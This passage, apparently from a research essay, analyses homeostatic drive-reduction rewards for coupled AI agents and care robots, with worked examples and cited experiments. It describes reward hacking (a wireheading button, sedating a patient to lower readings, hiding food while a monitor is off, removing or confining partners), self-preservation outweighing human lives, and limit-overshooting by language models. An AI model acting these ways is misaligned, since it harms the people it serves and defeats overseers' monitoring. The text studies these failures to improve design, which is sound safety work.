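Ray and Vohra prove that if other people's actions affect me only through how well off those people are, and the system of utilities is well behaved, then every equilibrium is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off. This holds even if some of the people hate each other.

It doesn't cover agents that feed each other, because passing food changes the partner's energy directly. Bourlès and colleagues find that when people can give money to those they care about, the outcome is typically not Pareto optimal. Each giver also gives less when others give more.

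Two helpers with first-order coupling show why. Both are at their set points, and each puts a weight of 0.5 on a third agent, which has a deviation of 2, and no weight on the other helper. Either helper can bring the third agent the two units of food it needs, which uses half a unit of the helper's energy. A helper that acts alone gets a reward of 1.75, and one that leaves the job to the other gets 2. If neither acts, both get nothing. If both act, the third agent ends up two units above its set point, as badly off as before, and each helper loses 0.25. If the helpers have to decide at the same moment and have learned the same policy, each helps with a probability of about 0.44 in equilibrium. The third agent then gets the right amount of food only 49 per cent of the time, nothing 32 per cent of the time, and too much the rest of the time. Yoshida and Man train both agents in their field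 world with a single shared network, so this problem might well arise there with three agents. Letting the helpers see who has already set off would largely remove it.

Concern for others also weakens an agent's bargaining position. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argue that altruism can leave everyone in a family worse off, partly because altruists invite exploitation and are reluctant to punish betrayal. A coupled agent has the same difficulty punishing its partner, because if it withholds food that would have lowered the partner's drive by 3, it loses 1.5 in reward itself. A partner that had learned this could stop looking for food.

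### Crowding

First-order coupling has no convergence problem, since an agent's coupled drive, D₁ = d₁ + w(d₂ + d₃ + …), is finite for any number of partners. But if w is 0.5 and the agent has ten partners whose drives equal its own, its own drive d₁ makes up only a sixth of D₁.

How much this matters depends on the kind of help. If the agent hands out food in small portions and its drive is the squared deviation from the set point, its own deviation won't exceed w times that of the partners it is feeding, however many there are. This limit doesn't hold when one action helps everyone. Suppose a robot can warm a hospital ward by running its battery two units below the set point, which raises its own drive by 4. Each patient's drive falls by 0.3, which the robot counts as 0.15. With one patient, the robot saves its battery. With thirty, the relief adds up to 4.5, so the robot runs its battery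 down even though each patient benefits only slightly.

Dividing w by the number of partners prevents this but gives each partner less weight. If w is 0.5 and there are ten partners, each has a weight of 0.05. If one of them has a deviation of 4, a unit of food lowers that partner's drive by 7 but the coupled drive by only 0.35. The agent will eat the food itself if its own deviation is above about 0.68. With an undivided weight of 0.5, it would pass the food on unless its own deviation was above 2.25. Averaging also lets the agent lower its coupled drive without anyone eating, by recruiting a well-fed partner. If its only partner has a drive of 9, adding a second one that is at its set point lowers the coupled drive by 2.25.

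Averaging makes nested coupling converge in a group of any size, as long as the undivided weight is below 1, but the effective weights still differ from the ones the designer set. Among eleven agents with an undivided weight of 0.5, for example, the effective weight on each partner is about 0.09 instead of 0.05.

The agent could instead respond only to its neediest partner, which avoids both crowding and dilution. But if two partners are equally hungry, feeding one earns the agent no reward until the other has eaten too. Any rule also has to divide a limited supply. Bourlès and colleagues show that when one person becomes more generous to another, people who depended indirectly on the giver can end up worse off, and inequality can rise.

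### When distress spreads between bodies

Everything so far in this section couples the drives and leaves the bodies alone. If the internal states themselves are coupled, distress passes back and forth over time. Let x₁ and x₂ be two agents' shortfalls. At every step each agent recovers a fraction r of its own shortfall and takes on a fraction c of the other's:

x₁(next) = (1 − r) x₁ + c x₂

x₂(next) = (1 − r) x₂ + c x₁

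Adding the equations shows that each step multiplies the total shortfall by 1 − r + c. Subtracting them shows that each step multiplies the difference by 1 − r − c. If r and c are between 0 and 1, the total and the difference both shrink to zero only when c is smaller than r, so each agent has to recover faster than it catches the other's distress. If the agents have different rates, the product of their catching rates has to be below the product of their recovery rates. A robot that catches a person's distress without passing any back is therefore always stable, provided both can recover.

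With r = 0.2, c = 0.1 and starting shortfalls of 0 and 3, the first agent's shortfall rises to 0.63 after five steps and then fades. Summed over all steps and both agents, the shortfall is 30, compared with 15 without coupling. This doubling occurs when neither agent helps the other. At c = 0.2, the agents' combined shortfall stays at 3, and each agent's shortfall settles at 1.5.

Nested coupling is the equilibrium of this process. If the second agent also loses 0.6 at every step, the shortfalls settle at 2 and 4. These are the same numbers as before, because c/r takes the place of w, but they are now the agents' real conditions.

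That is dangerous when a poor condition makes an agent less able to act, as in Yoshida and Man's field world. Suppose an agent with a shortfall above 2 can neither recover by itself nor help. The first agent starts at 0 and the second at 3, so the second can do neither from the start. With the same r and c, the first agent's shortfall passes 1 after five steps and 2 after sixteen. After that, neither can recover, and both get steadily worse. Earlier help can prevent this. For example, two units of food on the fifth step would bring the second agent's shortfall below 2, and both would recover.

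One-way coupling removes the spiral, but a partner's distress can still disable the helper. If the partner's shortfall is stuck at 3, the helper settles at a shortfall of 1.5 and can still act. If the partner's is stuck at 5, the helper settles at 2.5 and is disabled. The same would happen to a helper with ten partners who each had a constant shortfall of 0.5, even though none of them needed rescuing.

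## What the bounded reward does and does not prevent

The return from drive reduction cannot exceed the initial drive, however a designer couples two agents. Once every need in the drive is at its set point, more food, money or control over its surroundings gives the agent no further reward. This limit appeals to researchers in AI safety, who worry about *maximisers*, agents whose reward can grow without limit. The stock example is a machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips.

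### The case for bounded goals

Beren Millidge's *Preventing Goodheart with homeostatic rewards* (2022) uses hunger to argue that homeostatic rewards can guard against Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Eating is normally a good proxy for health, but an agent with a fixed reward for eating would eat until it died if it had surplus food. In animals, the reward shrinks with each mouthful and eventually turns negative. Millidge proposes using the same kind of feedback for other goals, so that an agent that has done well at one goal turns to another before pushing the first to an extreme.

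He adds that the loop must be tuned so that the penalty begins before the behaviour becomes harmful. Obesity is his example of tuning that no longer fits, now that food is richer and tastier than it was when human appetites evolved. Thirst is better tuned, and people don't ruin their health by drinking too much water.

In a later essay, *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, Millidge argues that an agent with a bounded goal it can reach fairly easily has much less reason to acquire money or influence as a means to that goal. Roland Pihlakas, who builds test environments for bounded goals, similarly argues that such goals lower the stakes of optimisation and so weaken the incentive for extreme actions.

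These arguments apply to drives with a set point, but not to the wider human ambitions that Millidge also includes. He describes these ambitions as following a logarithmic treadmill, on which each success counts for less than the last, but a logarithm has no upper limit. If an agent's reward is the logarithm of its wealth, each doubling earns it as much as the one before, so it always has a reason to double its wealth again. A robot that earns a separate reward for work also always has a reason to keep working, since the bound covers only the part of its return that comes from drive reduction.

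### Whether agents respect the bound

A bounded reward doesn't guarantee bounded behaviour, since an agent has to learn or understand where the limit is. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) compared agents in a small grid containing food. Some agents used DQN or PPO, which are standard learning algorithms, and another used GPT-4o mini, a language model that chose its moves from a text description. More food was always better in one task, while in another the agent lost points whenever it had eaten too little or too much.

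| Agent | Average score, unlimited food | Average score, food with limits |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.85 | −90.75 |
| DQN, best of three versions | 19.88 | −90.68 |
| PPO, best of three versions | 9.46 | −92.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.95 | −92.75 |
| Hand-written rules | 19.90 | 8.20 |

The second task is clearly solvable, but agents that were nearly perfect at the first task did about as badly on the second as agents moving at random. When the grid layout stayed the same throughout, the best learner improved only to −72.91. The scores combine the penalties for hunger and overeating, so they don't show whether the agents ate too little or too much. The agents were also scored on their level of need rather than on reducing it, so this is not a test of drive-reduction reward.

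Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, removed the grid and asked GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku to hold quantities near their targets for 100 steps. After each step, the models saw their levels and a reward that decreased as a level moved above or below its target. With one quantity, both models mostly succeeded. With two independent quantities, they often began well, then drove one far above its target while neglecting the other. In one run, starting at step 31, GPT-4o mini added five more units each time than the time before. By step 99 it was adding 325 at a time, and it finished almost 11,000 units above the target.

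Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that the models were copying the pattern of their own recent actions, or defaulting to maximisation when confused, but they tested neither explanation. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Neither was trained on this reward, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that an agent will stay within a limit just because its instructions include one.

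### Keeping a need met

Suppose instead that the agent maximises its return perfectly. It can't gain any reward at the set point, but it can still lose some by leaving it. Stuart Armstrong remarks in the 2011 post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that an agent with a bounded utility, having made all the paperclips it wants, might "obsessively count" them. Conitzer (2026) describes the same problem in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* for an agent whose only goal is to press a button. If the agent is still running after the press, it might gather resources to make sure the button went down.

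One can calculate how much security is worth to a drive-reducing agent. Suppose its drive is 0 and each step carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a permanent famine, which would raise its drive to 100. With γ at 0.99, this risk lowers its expected return by about 9.1. Halving the risk raises the expected return by 4.3, a second halving by 2.3, and a third by 1.2. If the agent must give up 1 unit of expected return for each halving, it stops after three, but if it must give up only 0.001, it stops after thirteen.

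The bound therefore limits the value of security to 9.1, but how many precautions the agent takes depends on how much reward it gives up for each additional one. Security is worth more when the discount factor is higher, and with γ at 0.999 the same famine risk lowers the return by 50. The set point doesn't directly limit precautions either, because it applies to the energy in the agent's body, which stored food doesn't raise. A designer who wants small stockpiles has to penalize the agent for keeping food in storage.

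Foresight makes stockpiling more attractive. Millidge notes that a trader could exploit homeostatic preferences by buying food cheaply from an agent that has just eaten and selling it back when the agent is hungry. An agent with foresight avoids this by keeping the food for later.

Armstrong's main argument is that a *satisficer*, an agent content once its expected utility reaches some level, could reach that level by turning itself into a maximiser. A commenter on the post gave an example. Sally is a satisficer who wants an expected nine paperclips. On a game show, she gets eight if she loses a coin toss, and if she wins she can take nine or refuse them and get ten. She would take the nine, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. Becoming a maximiser would raise her expectation to nine, because she would then refuse the nine and get ten, so she has a reason to become one.

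A drive-reducing agent doesn't need to make this change because it already maximises a bounded quantity, and Armstrong agrees in the comments that bounded agents of this sort are maximisers from the start. Rewriting itself to want unlimited food would be a mistake by its own standard, because overeating raises its drive. But another commenter's point does apply to it, which is that the easiest way to meet a limited need may be to build a helper that gathers resources without limit. The helper may keep going after its maker is satisfied, and the excess raises the maker's drive only if it affects one of the variables in that drive.

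Alex Turner and Prasad Tadepalli generalised the worry about power in 2022. Suppose going left leads to one room, going right leads to three, and the agent's goal makes one of the four rooms good. Three of the four possible goals send the agent right. Turner and Tadepalli prove results of this kind for many decision rules, including satisficing, provided changing the goal can redirect the agent's choices. A designer doesn't pick set points at random, so we can't infer much about any one machine by counting possible goals. But an agent that needs food today and warmth tomorrow has different goals at different times, so it benefits from choices that keep all of them within reach.

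One advantage of bounded needs is that others can meet them. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* recommends that developers give an AI what it wants when this takes few resources, such as a high score from a grader. It also warns that this stops being a solution once such AIs are vastly more powerful than people, because they would still be at high risk of taking control. In the famine example, an agent with a reliable supplier has little reason to seize the farm. But an agent that could run the farm itself with almost no effort would still gain from removing any risk the supplier posed.

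### A reason to stay switched on

Homeostasis serves to keep animals alive, and some builders of homeostatic machines want their machines to preserve themselves too. Kelkar (2021), in *Cognitive Homeostatic Agents*, doubts that artificial agents could become fully intelligent without self-preservation as an overarching objective.

A robot's self-preservation can conflict with the needs of the people it works with. Suppose a designer puts the robot and the people around it on the same scale, with 0 at the set point and 100 at death or destruction. Everyone is near their set point, and the robot can save one person from certain death by destroying itself. Its own drive would rise by 100, while the person's death would raise the coupled drive by 100w, where w is the coupling weight. If w is 0.5, the robot saves itself. It is indifferent when two people are in danger and sacrifices itself only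 for three or more. A weight of 0.5 seems generous when the robot is sharing out food, but here it makes the robot's survival count as much as two human lives.

The designer could raise w above 1 or give the robot's destruction a lower score. At a score of 10, the robot would sacrifice itself for one person. But the score must still be higher than the drive of any state in which the robot might have to keep working, or the robot would be rewarded for being destroyed.

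Scarcity would make the conflict routine. *Survival Games* tests language models in a simulation where they and humans need food to survive and there isn't enough. It presents deception and theft as among the choices this situation often leads to. The models don't have a drive-reduction reward, but a designer creates the same conflict by giving a machine needs that only a shared supply can meet.

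A robot with no drive of its own still has a reason to stay switched on if its reward depends on a partner's drive. Conitzer quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which applies equally to feeding a partner. Suppose such a robot looks after a person whose drive averages 0.4 with its help and would average 3 without it. With w at 0.5, being switched off lowers the robot's average reward by 1.3 if the person's condition still counts afterwards.

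If the reward calculation instead ends at shutdown, the person's last drive counts as though it lasted forever. The robot would rather be switched off just after a meal, when the person's drive is 0, than keep working with an average drive of 0.4. Conitzer deliberately proposes a similar preference, giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of being helpful. The AI would be kept in a weak enclosure with its off switch just outside, so it would do its job while it couldn't get out and shut itself down if it became capable enough to escape. The homeostatic robot would be a poor carer because it would want to switch itself off every time it had done its job well.

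### A button that resets the needs

Millidge suspects that many people would remove their own homeostatic loops if they could, to enjoy pleasures that never faded. This would be *wireheading*, which means changing the signal behind a reward instead of the condition the signal should measure. An agent with a bounded reward seems to gain little from wireheading, because the reward can't exceed a fixed maximum. Metoyer tested whether this limit protects the rest of an agent's task.

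The agents worked in two small grid worlds. In DoorKey, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Solving either task earns a reward of nearly 1 if the agent is quick and 0.1 if it only just meets the limit.

Metoyer added a drive-reduction reward with three needs. Seeing a new view relieves the need to explore, picking up the key relieves the need to grasp, and opening the door relieves the need to open. The needs grow at every step, by 1/160 in the main experiments, and an agent can earn at most 0.75 per episode by relieving them. In DoorKey, agents trained with PPO and this reward learned the task in all 20 runs at that growth rate, compared with 11 of 20 with the task reward alone. Further tests suggested that the benefit came from rewarding the steps towards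 the goal, not from the way the needs grew back.

Metoyer then added an action that sets all three needs to zero. Taking this action at the start of an episode gives the agent the full reward of 0.75 at once.

| Task | Runs that solved it without the button | Runs that solved it with the button |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| KeyCorridor | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The DoorKey runs tested two growth rates for the needs and two settings of the learning algorithm, and the button ruined all four combinations. Metoyer had expected 6 of the 20 KeyCorridor runs to succeed.

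At the end of training, the agents' choices were still close to random. In DoorKey they picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. They pressed the button on between 6 and 27 per cent of steps, compared with 14 per cent for random choices, and this was enough to keep their needs very low. When replayed on 200 layouts, they collected between 93 and 96 per cent of the maximum possible reward from drive reduction and almost no reward from the task.

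The reward didn't favour this behaviour. On each of the same 200 layouts, Metoyer found a way to press the button once or twice and also solve the task. Doing both earned a discounted return of at least 1.46, about twice what the trained agents got and well above the 0.75 available to an agent that never solves the task. The best policy therefore solves the task, but the learning algorithm did not find it.

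Metoyer suggests, but didn't test, that the button's frequent small rewards may keep an agent from learning from the rare, large reward for reaching the goal. An untrained agent already collects nearly all the reward available from drive reduction by pressing the button now and then by chance. Each press is rewarded immediately, while an agent acting at random rarely reaches the goal. The training logs are consistent with this explanation. Most agents reached the goal early, typically within the first 30,000 of their two million steps, but few learned to do so reliably. KeyCorridor agents without the button learned quickly, so the task wasn't too hard for the algorithm.

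With a penalty of 0.1 per button press, all 20 DoorKey runs succeeded, compared with 3 of 20 at a penalty of 0.01. In a simplified version of the task, the best policy stops using the button at a penalty of about 0.011, just above the one that failed. Agents with the 0.1 penalty still learned more slowly than agents without a button. Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep pressing at 0.1 and that about 3 of 20 would succeed.

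Some agents without the button also learned an unhelpful habit. When needs grew quickly in DoorKey, many repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, because each pick-up relieved a need. This happened in 18 of 20 runs when needs grew by 1/30 per step, and in none at 1/160. At a still faster growth rate, these agents had a net loss of more than 1.2 per episode from drive reduction, because their other two needs rose almost to the maximum while they repeated the loop. In KeyCorridor the habit appeared early in training and then faded.

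These experiments refute the idea that an exploit is harmless if its reward is small enough. They cover only two simple tasks and one learning algorithm, so they don't show how common the failure is.

### A button for the partner's needs

In a coupled agent, the equivalent button would reset the robot's reading of its partner's needs. The reward would still be bounded, because the coupled drive can't fall below zero. But Metoyer's finding that the best policy still solves the task doesn't carry over. In DoorKey, a separate reward for reaching the goal made it worth continuing after a press, whereas a coupled agent has no separate reward for feeding its partner. Feeding is worthwhile only because it lowers the partner's term, and pressing the button lowers that term too.

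Suppose w is 0.5, the partner's drive is 3 and helping would use half a unit of the robot's energy. If the robot is at its set point, feeding the partner gives a reward of 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25. Pressing the button gives 1.5, so an agent that maximises reward perfectly would press it. The objective is also at fault in this case, and improving the learner would only help it find the button sooner.

With a penalty of 0.1 per press, which was enough in DoorKey, pressing the button would still earn 0.15 more than helping. The penalty has to be above 0.25 before a well-fed robot prefers to help. For a robot with a deviation of 3, helping raises its own drive by 3.25 and isn't worthwhile, so the penalty must be at least 1.5 to stop it from pressing. The bound helps the designer choose a penalty that works in every case. If the partner's drive can't go above 100, no press can earn more than 50, so a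 penalty above 50 always rules out the button.

But a designer can only penalise tampering that the program detects. A robot that reads a person's need from their face could give them a sedative. If their expression relaxes and the reading falls from 3 to 0, the robot receives the same reward of 1.5 as it would for providing a meal. Nobody has yet run the coupled version of this experiment. Metoyer's agents had no partner, and Yoshida and Man's agents could alter the reading only by changing the partner's energy.

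### Causing a need and then relieving it

If its readings are accurate, a robot that earns reward by relieving its partner's hunger has no reason to cause that hunger. Suppose it takes away the partner's food, raising the partner's drive from 0 to 3, and returns the food on the next step. With w at 0.5 and γ at 0.99, the robot gets −1.5 and then 0.99 × 1.5 = 1.485, for a net loss of 0.015.

This protection disappears if the designer rewards falls in the partner's drive but ignores rises, perhaps to avoid punishing the robot for hunger it didn't cause. The cycle then earns the robot 1.485, and repeating it forever returns about 74.6, even though the partner had no needs at the start. If the reward also counts rises, the same endless cycle returns −0.75.

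A gap in the readings can have the same effect. Suppose a care robot's monitor is off at night and the reward calculation restarts each morning from the first reading. If the robot hides the food while the monitor is off, it starts the day with a partner at 3 and earns 1.5 for breakfast. The bound still holds within each day, but the robot chooses the starting drive. The designer can close this gap by comparing each morning's first reading with the previous evening's last one.

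Even with complete readings, the loss of 0.015 is small. The robot loses this much when its partner is hungry for one step, and it would lose the same amount if a failed harvest had caused the hunger, because drive reduction does not depend on who caused a need. If the partner stays hungry for ten steps before the robot returns the food, the loss is still only 0.14, so the robot would borrow the food for that long if doing so earned it 0.2 from another task. With γ at 0.999, the loss over ten steps would be only about 0.015. A designer who thinks that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it needs to add a separate penalty for causing harm or a rule against it.

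### Removing the partner

An agent can lower a badly designed coupled drive by walking away from a distressed partner or by getting rid of the partner. If the program drops the term for a partner who has died, the coupled drive falls by w times that partner's drive. The agent gets the same reward as it would for relieving the partner completely, and the reduction is permanent because the partner can't get hungry again.

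The program could instead freeze a dead partner's term at its last value, or set it to a maximum, such as the 100 that marks the limits of survival in Yoshida and Man's grid world. The table compares these rules for a partner whose drive would average 0.4 over the rest of its life if the agent cared for it. The figures use w = 0.5 and leave out the agent's own costs.

| What the agent does | Partner starts hungry, at 3 | Partner starts at its set point |
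|---|---|---|
| Cares for the partner | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Removes it, term dropped | 1.5 | 0 |
| Removes it, term frozen | 0 | 0 |
| Removes it, term set to 100 | −48.5 | −50 |

If the term is dropped, removing the partner gives a higher return than caring for it in both columns. If the term is frozen, the agent gains nothing by removing a hungry partner but still gains by removing a well-fed one. The best policy would then be to feed the partner before removing it, for a return of 1.5. The same incentive would lead an agent to eat and then end its own life at the set point.

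Of the three rules, only setting the term to its maximum makes care always better. Yoshida and Man's grid world has the same effect for starvation, because a starving Partner has already reached a drive of 100 when the run ends. But if a Possessor could end the run by pushing a well-fed Partner off a cliff, the Partner's term would freeze near zero.

The maximum also causes problems when the robot can't tell a death from a departure. A patient might move house, ask for a different carer or take off the sensor. If the program treats a missing signal as a death, each of these lowers the robot's reward by up to 50, which gives it a strong reason to prevent them, even by locking the patient in. If the program instead drops a patient's term when they leave, the robot gains by driving away the people who need it most. The designer has to let people leave without rewarding or punishing the robot,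 for instance by continuing to estimate their condition afterwards, and has to confirm deaths in a way the robot can't influence.
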